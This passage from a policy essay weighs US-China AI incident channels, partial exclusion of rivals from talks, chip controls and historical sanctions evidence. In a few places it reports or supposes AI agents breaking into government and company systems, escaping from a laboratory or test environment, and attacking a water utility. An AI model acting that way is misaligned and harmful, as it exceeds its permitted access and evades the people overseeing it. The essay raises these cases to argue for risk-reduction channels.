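The Australian case also shows a weakness in the argument, because governments can share information only as quickly as companies supply it. Australia and the United States have excellent channels, but according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the Australian government did not learn of the June intrusion until September.

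### Two incidents from 2026

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts the episode from a CNN report. The episode is good evidence that an AI error can bring two nuclear powers close to a clash, but weaker evidence for an incident channel, because officials who believed the report did not know there was a malfunction to disclose. A line between the two militaries might have helped if someone had used it to ask about the ship.

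Hugging Face contained a July break-in with help from an open Chinese model made by Z.ai. Xiao takes this as a sign of how much international cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly. But anyone can download an open model, so the defenders did not need a channel to Beijing, or even good relations with it.

### Contacts that take years to build

American defence officials proposed a crisis line to the Chinese military in the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed to set one up in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. The delay was presumably political, since a telephone line does not take that long to install. This history is therefore a better argument for keeping existing channels than for expecting new ones soon.

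Personal contacts also take time to build. Brookings and Tsinghua have held track 2 talks on AI and national security in neutral countries since 2019 (Brookings, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*). Sisson and Jiang both took part, and they published their proposals about two weeks before the September summit. Another group of American researchers went to China in spring 2026 to explain their concerns about loss of control over AI and hear the Chinese view (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*).

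A shared vocabulary may matter even more. Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. Bessent's two descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding differed in this way, even though he spoke for only one government. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, note that some AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese, and that subtly wrong translations seem to have misled Americans about Chinese AI policy. They suggest that experts compile a glossary together. Work on a shared glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists cooperate on nuclear security.

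Contact can also correct what each side believes about the other. Guest and his co-authors retell a story from Peter Jones, a veteran organizer of track 2 talks. Two groups each believed that politics was messy on their own side and orderly on the other, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones pointed out the contradiction, and the deadlock ended.

The September agreement doesn't show that officials can improvise a channel. They prepared it in trade talks over a weekend, but they produced only a sentence, and the working rules are still missing. Hours before the White House published it, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think-tank in California, argued that Washington and Beijing needed "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis (Kelly and colleagues).

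### Rules that China helped to write

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, held a small private workshop on what the Bletchley summit should achieve. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported that several participants saw the summit as perhaps the only chance to bring China into productive talks. The G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, would exclude China by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress. Participants also doubted that chip restrictions would do more than delay dangerous Chinese models.

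The workshop participants who favored inviting China to the summit mainly argued that it would be more likely to adopt rules if it could see itself as a "co-creator" of them. They thought the best time to involve China was while its AI policy still had some "plasticity", because it would have less reason to accept other people's rules once it had written its own regulations and made its own policy statements. One participant thought that inviting China would make the summit less productive. Participants also noted that other governments might lose enthusiasm, disagreement might increase, and people might avoid some subjects in front of Chinese officials.

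Viscount Camrose, Britain's minister for AI, made a similar case, telling City A.M. that having one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world "would not be safe". In reply to Truss's objections, he distinguished safety from technological innovation, which Britain would share only with allies. That distinction is harder to maintain in a detailed discussion of how a model works than at a summit.

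Chinese commentators also paid attention to the terms of the invitation. Qin An of the China Society of Police Law responded to the reported plan to admit China to only half the programme by complaining of a "small circle" of American allies, in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). Shen Yi, another Chinese expert quoted in the article, thought the summit might lose all significance if China stayed away.

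Later events support the co-creation argument only in part. China signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul six months later. AI governance had probably already become harder to shape before Bletchley began, since Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It has since opened a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. One invitation did not stop China from building its own forums, though China had fairly good reason to want them after being left out of the testing arrangements at Bletchley.

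### When talking does harm

Guest and his co-authors published their paper through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think-tank, the day before Bletchley opened. They deal mainly with track 2 talks among technical experts, which they expect would help participants understand the risks better and could lead to deeper cooperation between governments. The paper is not independent of the workshop findings, because Fynn Heide, a co-author, was also the participant who argued that the summit could influence China.

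The paper acknowledges that talks could backfire. People who hear that AI could cause a catastrophe also hear that it could be extremely powerful, and some respond by wanting to build it faster, a reaction the paper reports from firsthand experience. It advises organizers to focus on accidents and spend little time on military uses, because discussing those encourages people to think about winning.

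Talks can also hurt participants politically. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together Soviet and Western scientists from 1957, get some of the credit for the treaties that limited nuclear tests and missile defences, but Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided them for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. One recommendation is to invite experts from other countries so that the meetings look less like private dealings with an enemy.

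Finally, they worry that researchers will give away methods for building stronger models. They think the extra risk is small, since a researcher who wants to share such a method can publish it, and one who wants to keep it secret will be especially careful in front of a rival. A spy would be less careful, so they also favour screening participants and banning technical details that would help build stronger systems.

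### Failure, leverage and excuses

Talks may achieve nothing, and little came of the Geneva round. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, argue that talks should lay the groundwork for a common understanding rather than negotiate specific outcomes. That is a sensible aim for a first meeting, but governments could claim that almost any meeting had met it. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) sets a better test by asking for a way to define urgent safety concerns, but the two governments have not published one.

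There is also little empirical evidence that hotlines in general work, according to *Call me maybe*, a short review for Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors. Supporters reply that hotlines are cheap. A line that prevented one mistaken retaliation in fifty years would be well worth having, even though nobody could demonstrate its value in the meantime.

An adversary may also use a channel as leverage. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it has left hotline calls unanswered in earlier crises. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither government has an incentive to bargain over a channel that both see as useful. They point to China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi also called for early warning and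 emergency response systems for AI.

That reply is too optimistic. Collisions at sea endanger Chinese sailors too, yet Beijing suspended talks about them. Even Xiao, who wants emergency contact points, suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. An American hawk would see that as a demand for concessions in exchange for talks.

A government gains nothing by closing a channel to stop its rival from closing it. The threat of closure gives the rival leverage only if the government made concessions to get the channel or has come to depend on it. Washington can therefore keep the channel open and refuse to make concessions for it. It did roughly this in September, when it tightened its chip controls in the same week that it agreed to the incident channel.

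The hardest objection to answer is that talks excuse inaction. A president reluctant to add guardrails, as Trump said he was in September, can point to the dialogue when asked what he is doing about safety. Much of the necessary work needs no foreign partner. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by Concordia, an AI safety organization, that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. Beijing could immediately require all ten to do so. Guest et al. offer a partial reply. They argue that each country may skip precautions because it expects the other to, and that a public account of shared concerns would make this harder to justify.

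Some critics fear that the talks will go too far. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports discussion but warns against drifting into enforceable limits on American companies, as it says happened with warships in the Washington Naval Treaty. A line for reporting accidents imposes no such limits, so the objection applies to agreements that might follow.

### What has to be true

The case for open channels holds even if the rival is untrustworthy, as long as there are accidents that both governments want to prevent. If most of the danger comes from attacks that one government ordered, an incident channel will do little except carry denials. The channel also depends on each government learning promptly about failures in its own laboratories. Elmgren and Koh accept that neither country has good domestic reporting yet, but they would start on the channel now because waiting for better reporting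 could take too long.

A risk-reduction channel is worth keeping open only if it reveals few secrets and the other side answers. Governments can describe an accident without explaining how to build the model, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises American officials to work with the leading AI companies to avoid revealing secrets by mistake.

Unlike Sunak's reason for inviting China, this case also applies to Russia, because none of these conditions requires the rival to be a leading AI power. An AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory could break into a Russian network as easily as a Chinese one, and Moscow would have to decide how to interpret the intrusion.

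## The case for partial exclusion

A government can punish Moscow or Beijing without cutting every contact. It can exclude the rival from a summit, send a deputy instead of a minister to meetings, cancel official dinners or restrict trade, and still answer the hotline for incidents. Supporters of partial exclusion agree with advocates of punishment that withholding status and trade may hurt a rival that values them. They also agree with advocates of open channels that accidents still happen during disputes.

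Governments used partial exclusion long before AI safety talks began. The United States downgraded its annual naval safety talks with the Soviet Union in 1980 and 1985 but did not end them. In 2022 it opened a communication line to the Russian defence ministry soon after suspending nuclear talks with Russia.

At the Bletchley summit, Britain gave China a public seat but kept it out of the testing arrangement. This suits a host worried about spying, whereas a host that wanted to punish China would withhold the seat, which carries the prestige, and keep the working contact.

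### RAND's preference for protocols

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, sorts talks by how much technology they would give away and doesn't discuss punishment. Because many safety methods can also make a model more capable, it suggests that "the safer bet" may be to avoid technical cooperation and talk instead about risk-management protocols and incident reporting.

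Officials would have plenty to discuss within those limits without having to explain how their countries' companies train models. They could compare the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with the one from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They could try to define red lines, the thresholds at which a model's abilities or tendencies call for more concern. They could also share what they have learned from running government safety institutes.

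The United States might even learn more than China from the talks. According to the commentary, the United States clearly leads in technical safety, but all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. If American officials expect to learn from a meeting, cancelling it is a poor way to punish China.

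A RAND commentary also gives a reason to continue low-level contact during a dispute. During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action links, the code locks that stop a nuclear weapon from being armed, with the Soviet Union. The commentary credits earlier contact between experts for part of that success and says the lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Meetings that only repeat points of agreement may therefore be worth holding, because experts who already know each other can cooperate more later.

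Judging talks by leakage or by prestige favours keeping the incident channel, which gives away little technology and confers little status. The two criteria lead to different decisions on summits and technical exchange. A summit leaks almost nothing, so RAND's argument gives no reason to refuse China a seat, but a government that wanted to punish China would exclude it from summits first. Technical exchange carries little prestige but may leak a lot. Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release comes close to the work that RAND would avoid, unless "best practices" turns out to mean procedures, such as who has to approve a release.

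### Chip controls and talks in the same week

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Until then, they could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in places such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence to supply chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a parent there. They also need one to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, had estimated that rented overseas data centres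 would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Beijing protested on Tuesday. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation in the same statement (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

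The rule took effect on Thursday, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. The Chinese readout of the meeting mentions AI risks but not chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said on Friday that the understanding about human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it.

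Beijing then held back. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to earlier chip controls, and could have retaliated again just by letting the suspension run out. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the new curbs separate from the trade truce, but that it "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

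Two governments can fight over chips and talk about AI risk in the same week. This is only moderate evidence for partial exclusion, because it isn't clear that the chip rule was a punishment. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and in its announcement it named no Chinese conduct that would get the rule lifted. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, offers other motives. The department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Trump often takes punitive technology measures before meeting Xi.

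Washington also did not lower the rank of the officials involved or scale back the ceremony. If Beijing mainly wants to be treated as an equal, it got that in Shenzhen, which may be why the chip rule did so little damage. Xi also has reason to want a quiet year, because a party leadership congress is due in 2027.

The main contact to survive the week was a conversation between the presidents that was not very deep. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two men took quite different positions on the same day. Partial exclusion is supposed to protect working contacts, but neither government has announced a session of the AI dialogue since September.

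### A break-even comparison

A government deciding whether to suspend a particular contact can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. The expected gain is

B = s × C + D

and the expected loss is

K = λ × (T + r) × u × h × H

The values in the table are invented. They only show how the comparison works, in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | Evidence available |
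|---|---|---|---|
| s | Added chance that the rival makes the wanted concession | 0.05 | Past suspensions and sanctions, with much argument about causes |
| C | Value of that concession | 50 | None; a political judgement |
| D | Other gains, such as deterring other states | 3 | Very little |
| λ | Incidents a year in which contact could matter | 0.5 | A short record of AI incidents |
| T | Years the contact is suspended | 1 | Dates of past suspensions |
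| r | Years needed to restore it afterwards | 1 | Dates of past resumptions |
| u | Chance that the rival answers | 0.5 | Past calls on other crisis lines |
| h | Cut in the chance of grave harm if it does answer | 0.02 | Mostly guesswork |
| H | Size of that harm | 1,000 | Mostly guesswork |

Suspending the incident channel yields an expected gain of 0.05 × 50 + 3, or 5.5. It also means two years without contact, in which the government should expect one relevant incident. The rival would have had an even chance of answering, and an answer would have reduced the probability of a disaster, valued at a loss of 1,000, by two percentage points. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 10. This exceeds the gain, so the government should keep the channel open.

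The result changes if the rival often fails to answer calls. With the other values fixed, the loss from suspending the channel is 20 × u, where u is the probability that the rival would answer. This equals the gain from punishment when u is 0.275, so the government does better to suspend the channel if u is below that.

The same calculation clearly favors excluding a rival from a summit. Ministers at a summit do little to resolve an incident, so we can set h to 0.001 and keep the other values unchanged. The loss from exclusion then drops to 0.5, while the gain stays at 5.5. The real gap is probably wider, because the rival loses more status from a public snub than from a disconnected telephone line.

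The loss from suspending the incident channel depends heavily on how long the channel takes to restore. If the two sides could reopen it as soon as the quarrel ended, r would be zero and the loss would be 5, so a one-year suspension would be just worthwhile. If rebuilding took three years, the loss would be 20. A government that wants the option of suspending contact with little loss should therefore make the channel easy to restart, by keeping the equipment running and the contact lists current.

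The word "added" in the definition of s may matter even more. If Washington is already withholding chips, closing an incident line will probably add little pressure. With s at 0.01, for example, the gain falls to 3.5, and the channel is worth keeping even if the rival answers one call in five. I think this is the best argument for partial exclusion because it applies even to a government that strongly wants to punish.

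RAND's concern about leaks belongs under D, because a cancelled meeting reveals no secrets. If stopping leaks raised D from 3 to 8, the gain would be 10.5, enough to justify ending a technical exchange that prevented as much harm as the incident channel.

### Filling in the values

Past cases are most useful for estimating T, r and u. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 and agreed to resume them in November 2023, but the two countries' theatre commanders did not speak until September 2024. The suspension lasted about fifteen months, and restoring the commanders' contact took about ten more, so a year is roughly right for each. The closest evidence for u is the record of older crisis lines, but it may not apply to the AI channel because, as EconoTimes noted, neither government has explained what happens after an alert.

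We have about a year of useful experience for estimating λ. The AI agents that caused trouble in 2026 broke into an Australian government service and an American company, and neither incident required a call to Beijing. The values of h and H are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Someone who sets H at 10,000 will keep almost every channel, while someone who sets D at 20 will close most of them. The formula won't settle their argument, but they could use it to find out which number they disagree about.

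The formula also treats the quantities as independent, but the rival is probably less likely to answer during a quarrel, when the call matters most.

Its most serious omission is retaliation. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials did allow for this in November, when they were preparing for a possible Chinese response to the chip rule. Suppose that a rival excluded from a summit might respond by closing the incident channel for as long as in the first example. The expected loss from excluding it would then be 0.5 plus 10 times the probability of that response. At a probability of one half, the loss is 5.5, which cancels the whole gain. Excluding a rival can therefore leave a government worse off even if the rival's seat at the summit has almost no value for safety.

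### Will the target accept the distinction?

Critics of partial exclusion doubt that a proud government will see it as a lesser insult than full exclusion. If Beijing treats not being invited to some talks as a complete break, Washington will lose the incident channel anyway.

China cut safety contacts over grievances about Taiwan in 2022 and again in 2024. But when Washington tightened chip controls in December 2024, China retaliated by restricting mineral exports, which kept the dispute within trade. On this short record, an arms sale to Taiwan threatens the AI dialogue more than a chip rule does. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, according to Xinhua.

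None of these cases involved a downgrade of AI talks. The closest is Bletchley, which China attended despite the reported plan to admit it to only half the programme. But that was a first invitation, and losing a seat it already had would probably hurt China more.

A government can lower the risk by telling the rival privately, before it announces the penalty, which contacts will continue. It should also be careful about where it sends lower-ranking officials. Sending a deputy to a summit is a harmless way to show displeasure. But a junior official on an incident channel may have no authority to act on a message in the middle of the night, so showing displeasure there would damage the channel the government meant to protect.

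### One department with two jobs

Partial exclusion also needs officials who can keep punishment separate from safety, but in Washington the same people handle both. Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks for the AI dialogue, which grew out of the trade talks. According to the press release from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the November chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

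Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, explained Beijing's patience partly by saying that American agencies have "different practices". Beijing can overlook the chip rule by blaming one agency and continuing to deal with another, but this is harder when the department that leads the AI dialogue also wrote the rule. Chinese negotiators have good reason to raise chips with the Treasury in the AI dialogue, as they did in Geneva. American negotiators may be tempted to make concessions on chips in return for a better safety agreement, or to neglect the safety agreement to get a trade deal. The tariff truce is due to expire in January, so this temptation will be strong when the presidents meet in Miami.

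Having one department do both jobs has some advantages. Bessent can tell Beijing with authority that the chip rule does not affect the incident channel. The Treasury and the Commerce Department had differed publicly over chip restrictions, and two departments that disagree could give Beijing different accounts of American policy.

The simplest remedy would be for the Treasury to keep leading the policy talks while duty officers with no role in trade run the incident channel. These officers would have nothing to bargain with, so they could pass on a warning even at the height of a tariff dispute. They would still need a direct line to someone senior enough to act.

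### A channel as a shield

If Washington promises to keep the incident channel open whatever Beijing does, the promise may protect China from punishment. Officials who value the channel will argue against sanctions because Beijing might stop answering. Xiao's suggestion that both governments avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue would make this caution a rule.

Washington showed little such caution in the autumn of 2026. In October China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and the chip rule came later, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But the incident channel had hardly been put into practice yet. American officials would have more to lose once it had helped them handle a real incident.

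The harder problem is how to respond to a report. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory breaks into an American water utility and Beijing calls within the hour to report it. If Washington uses the report to justify sanctions on the laboratory, Beijing will hesitate to call again. But if it lets the laboratory off, a quick call becomes a way to escape punishment, perhaps even for a deliberate attack.

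In American aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Washington and Beijing could adopt a similar rule, agreeing not to use a report as grounds for punishment but remaining free to act on what their own investigators find.

The comparison with NASA's pilot reports is imperfect in two ways. NASA removes the pilot's name before it shares a report, whereas a government that receives a call from Beijing knows who is calling. And the victim of an AI intrusion often can't tell a mistake from an attack, which is why it needs the channel. Some laboratories that deserved punishment would escape it, but without the call, American investigators might never have found out which laboratory to punish.

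## Does exclusion change a state's behaviour?

The break-even comparison used an invented figure of 5 per cent for the added chance that punishing a rival wins the desired concession. Researchers have measured similar effects for sanctions, though mostly for trade bans, asset freezes and embassy closures.

### How often punishment works

A widely used database from the Peterson Institute for International Economics covers almost 200 cases of sanctions. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports that about two in three failed. Another database, from the Geneva Graduate Institute, covers every targeted sanction that the United Nations imposed between 1991 and 2014. It divides 23 country sanctions regimes into 63 episodes, each rated against three purposes: coercing a target into changing its conduct, constraining it by cutting off money or weapons, and signalling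 that it has broken a norm. The sanctions succeeded at coercion 10 per cent of the time, and at constraint or signalling 27 per cent.

Excluding a state from AI talks takes no money or weapons away from it, so 10 per cent is probably closer to an upper limit than an estimate. China is also a difficult target. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that single-party states give in less readily than regimes built around one ruler, which depend more on money from abroad.

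A small penalty might still win a small concession if the target knows what is wanted. A 2011 study of almost 900 sanctions episodes found that targets met 53 per cent of specific demands but only 18 per cent of ambiguous ones. Drezner's *How not to sanction* (2022) attributes the failure of sanctions against Iraq and Iran partly to unclear and inconsistent demands. By this standard, much of the case against China's seat at AI talks is a poor basis for a punishment. A government cannot "become trustworthy" by a certain date, but it could meet a demand to "close these accounts and stop these six firms from distilling American models".

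The failure rates also leave out the threats that worked. If a government gives way when a rival threatens to exclude it, no exclusion follows and the case isn't recorded. Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that threats work better than imposed sanctions. In their view, when a government has to carry out a threat, it has failed to persuade the target to weigh the costs accurately, and the target has underestimated the government's resolve. But rivals will ignore threats from a government that never excludes anybody, because those threats aren't credible.

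About 40 per cent of the successes in changing conduct came in the first year, while more than 60 per cent of the failures lasted over three years. This is partly because weak or half-willing targets yield early. Even so, a suspension that has produced nothing after two years is unlikely to produce anything in the third, and the government that imposed it is still going without the contact it cut off.

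### Closed embassies and hard cases

Tara Maller, an American political scientist, studied how diplomatic contact affected more than 100 episodes of US economic sanctions. She reported in Gulf News' *Diplomacy, not sanctions, will help* that the probability of sanctions failing rose from 42 to 73 per cent when the United States closed its embassy in the target country.

Maller (2010), in *Diplomacy Derailed*, argued that diplomatic sanctions deprive the punishing government of information, a means of communication and influence over the target. This was a reply to critics of engagement, who see few drawbacks in isolating a regime this way. Without people in the country, the government knows less about which officials can deliver a concession. It also finds it harder to explain what it wants or to see whether the sanctions hurt the intended people. The US Treasury office that runs sanctions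 relies heavily on intelligence from inside the target country. Consulates supply some of this intelligence by reporting on events outside the capital, as the Jamestown Foundation's *West Losing Its Eyes and Ears in Russia with Consulate Closures* points out.

Maller's main example is Libya. Between 1980 and 1989 the United States isolated Muammar Gaddafi's government and imposed economic sanctions, but made little progress against Libyan terrorism. Between 1999 and 2006 it talked to the Libyans again, and Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, compensated the victims' families and gave up its weapons of mass destruction. But renewed contact wasn't the only change. The United Nations had imposed its own sanctions in 1992, with a narrow demand that Libya hand over two suspects, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 gave Gaddafi a new reason to worry about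 his weapons programme. Contact and pressure worked together in Libya, so the case can't show how much the contact contributed.

The same doubt hangs over the figures of 42 and 73 per cent. Washington doesn't close embassies at random. It closes them in countries such as Iran, where relations have collapsed and sanctions would probably fail whatever its diplomats did. Suppose that closing an embassy has no effect at all, that sanctions fail in 35 per cent of easy cases and 80 per cent of hard ones, and that most closures happen in hard cases. These invented numbers reproduce Maller's gap almost exactly:

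| Embassy | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 84% | 16% | 42% |
| Closed | 16% | 84% | 73% |

Researchers can adjust for measured differences between countries, but not for unmeasured hostility. This is some reason for concern, because an early version of *The Effect of Conflict on Diplomatic Representation* (2020) found that short-term changes in diplomatic representation differed significantly between years with and without conflict. States may well withdraw their diplomats after a quarrel has already begun.

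Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, used the arrival dates of American ambassadors to pick out departures that had nothing to do with a quarrel. These ambassadors usually serve for about three years, so one who arrived in 2000 will probably leave in 2003 whether or not relations are good. Malis then checked whether the United States and the host country were more likely to enter a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force short of war, in a year when the ambassador changed.

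In data from 1960 onwards, a change of ambassador raised the chance of such a dispute by an estimated 2.2 percentage points, from a base of about 1 per cent, though anything from almost zero to a little over 4 points would fit the data. Malis thinks this is because the ambassador is usually the American official who cares most about good relations with the host country, and an acting replacement carries less weight in arguments with the Pentagon or Congress.

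In his data, countries that already had abnormal relations with Washington can also distort a simple comparison. Across all countries, disputes began in 3.3 per cent of the years with a change or vacancy and 1 per cent of the years without. The first figure fell to 1.9 per cent once he left out countries with which Washington had broken off relations or never had normal ones, so those countries accounted for more than half of the raw gap.

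Malis's result is better evidence than Maller's that contact itself matters, but he measured the risk of a clash after a routine gap in staffing. A government that suspends talks as a punishment wants a concession, and may accept some extra risk to get it. His explanation still applies to AI, because closing a dialogue also removes the officials whose job is to argue for it. If Washington suspended the AI dialogue, its embassy in Beijing would remain open, so most of the losses Maller describes would not occur. Washington would lose something narrower, such as knowing which Chinese official handles a model that has escaped from its test environment.

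### Stigma without reform

Suspension from an international organisation resembles exclusion from AI talks more than a trade ban does, because the state loses mainly a seat and some standing. According to *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a 2024 draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, such organisations have suspended members 104 times since 1939. More than half of the suspensions followed coups, rigged elections or similar attacks on democracy.

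Suspension damaged the states' reputations. Their political risk scores worsened, investors lost confidence in them and other organisations added penalties. But suspension alone had no effect on how democratic they were, how soon they held an election or whether a civil war broke out.

The damage fell mainly on democracies, partly democratic states and weak economies, and China is none of these. It was also greater when most of the organisation's members were democracies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also argue that suspension hurts because it comes from a community the state chose to join, whereas a government can dismiss outsiders' criticism as meddling. China never joined a club of AI democracies, so it can dismiss that club's disapproval fairly easily.

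### The boycott of German science

In October 1914, 93 German scholars and artists, including the physicist Max Planck, signed an appeal denying that German troops had committed crimes in Belgium. Allied scientists did not forgive them, and in 1919 the Allied academies founded the International Research Council in Brussels and barred Germany and its wartime partners from it. This also kept German scientists out of many international congresses.

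It was never clear what the Germans had to do to be readmitted. The Allied academies had said in 1918 that personal relations could not resume until the Central Powers were fit to rejoin the civilised nations, but did not say how they would judge this. By 1921 most of the surviving signatories of the appeal had expressed some regret, *The New York Times* reported, but the Council kept its ban for another five years. When it invited the Germans in 1926, their academies refused. They had come to see the Council as an instrument of their enemies, and some German scientists had been running their own boycott.

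*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how this harmed science by comparing scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Allied scientists who had relied on German work were among those affected. The losses were about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

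The study can't fully separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war, which had stopped the exchange of journals and letters for four years before the Council existed. A similar boycott of AI researchers would also block less information, because both sides can read each other's papers online the day they appear. It would mostly restrict unpublished knowledge, such as which safety tests failed and why, because researchers tend to share that in conversation.

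### Moscow in 1980

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 it exiled Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and its best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. The US government wanted the troops withdrawn, and American scientists wanted Sakharov allowed back to Moscow. President Jimmy Carter put most official exchanges on hold, in addition to his grain embargo and Olympic boycott. In February the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy. Individual visits could continue, and the two navies continued their annual safety talks.

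In the same year, the American academy set up a committee on international security and arms control. Its members began meeting a Soviet Academy group in 1981, while the joint seminars were still frozen. The American academy was therefore discussing nuclear weapons with its Soviet counterpart while refusing to discuss ordinary science. This made some sense, because Soviet scientists valued a seminar on chemistry more than Americans needed one, whereas the arms-control meetings dealt with a danger to both countries. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist on the Soviet side, later advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

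Moscow made neither concession while the pressure was at its height. Sakharov came home in December 1986, after nearly seven years, and the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Much of the punishment had ended by the time Sakharov was released. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in November 1985 to renew exchanges, and the two academies had signed a new agreement in the spring of 1986. The obvious cause of Sakharov's release is that the Soviet Union had a new leader. Supporters of engagement would be taking too much credit if they claimed it as a success for contact, and so would supporters of the boycott if they said Gorbachev freed him to be rid of an embarrassment they had kept alive.

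The boycott was probably more effective as a message. American scientists gave up meetings that some of them valued, and their Soviet colleagues almost certainly knew why. The boycott may have made the Soviet authorities more careful with Sakharov, though nobody can show this.

### NATO and Russia after Crimea

On 1 April 2014, two weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's foreign ministers suspended all practical civilian and military cooperation with Moscow. They demanded that Russia respect Ukraine's borders and resume complying with international law. They kept the NATO-Russia Council so that ambassadors could still meet.

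Practical cooperation between NATO and Russia had included training counter-narcotics officers from Afghanistan and Central Asia and maintaining Afghan helicopters. Through the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, NATO members and Russia also shared air traffic data so that a hijacked airliner near their borders would not surprise either side. Of these programmes, the airspace system most resembles an AI incident channel because it protected both sides against a third party. Its loss added little to the much heavier pressure that economic sanctions were already putting on Moscow over Crimea.

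Russia kept Crimea, continued to support the war in eastern Ukraine and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Exclusion failed to change Russian policy, but the failure is uninformative because there was no reason to expect a cancelled training course to achieve what economic sanctions and the Ukrainian army together could not.

After 2014 the Council met a few times a year at most. In October 2021 NATO expelled eight members of the Russian mission as undeclared intelligence officers, and Russia responded by closing the mission and NATO's offices in Moscow. The Council last met on 12 January 2022. The expulsion was a response to spying rather than to Russia's conduct in Ukraine, but it led to the loss of a working contact four months before the full-scale invasion. A permanent mission would surely not have stopped the invasion, but it might have been useful afterwards, when stray missiles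 and drones began to land in NATO countries.

NATO was one of many bodies that cut Russia off, some by expelling it and others through milder measures. Burmester and von Borzyskowski note in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations* that researchers know much less about these decisions than about the economic sanctions.

### NASA's closed door

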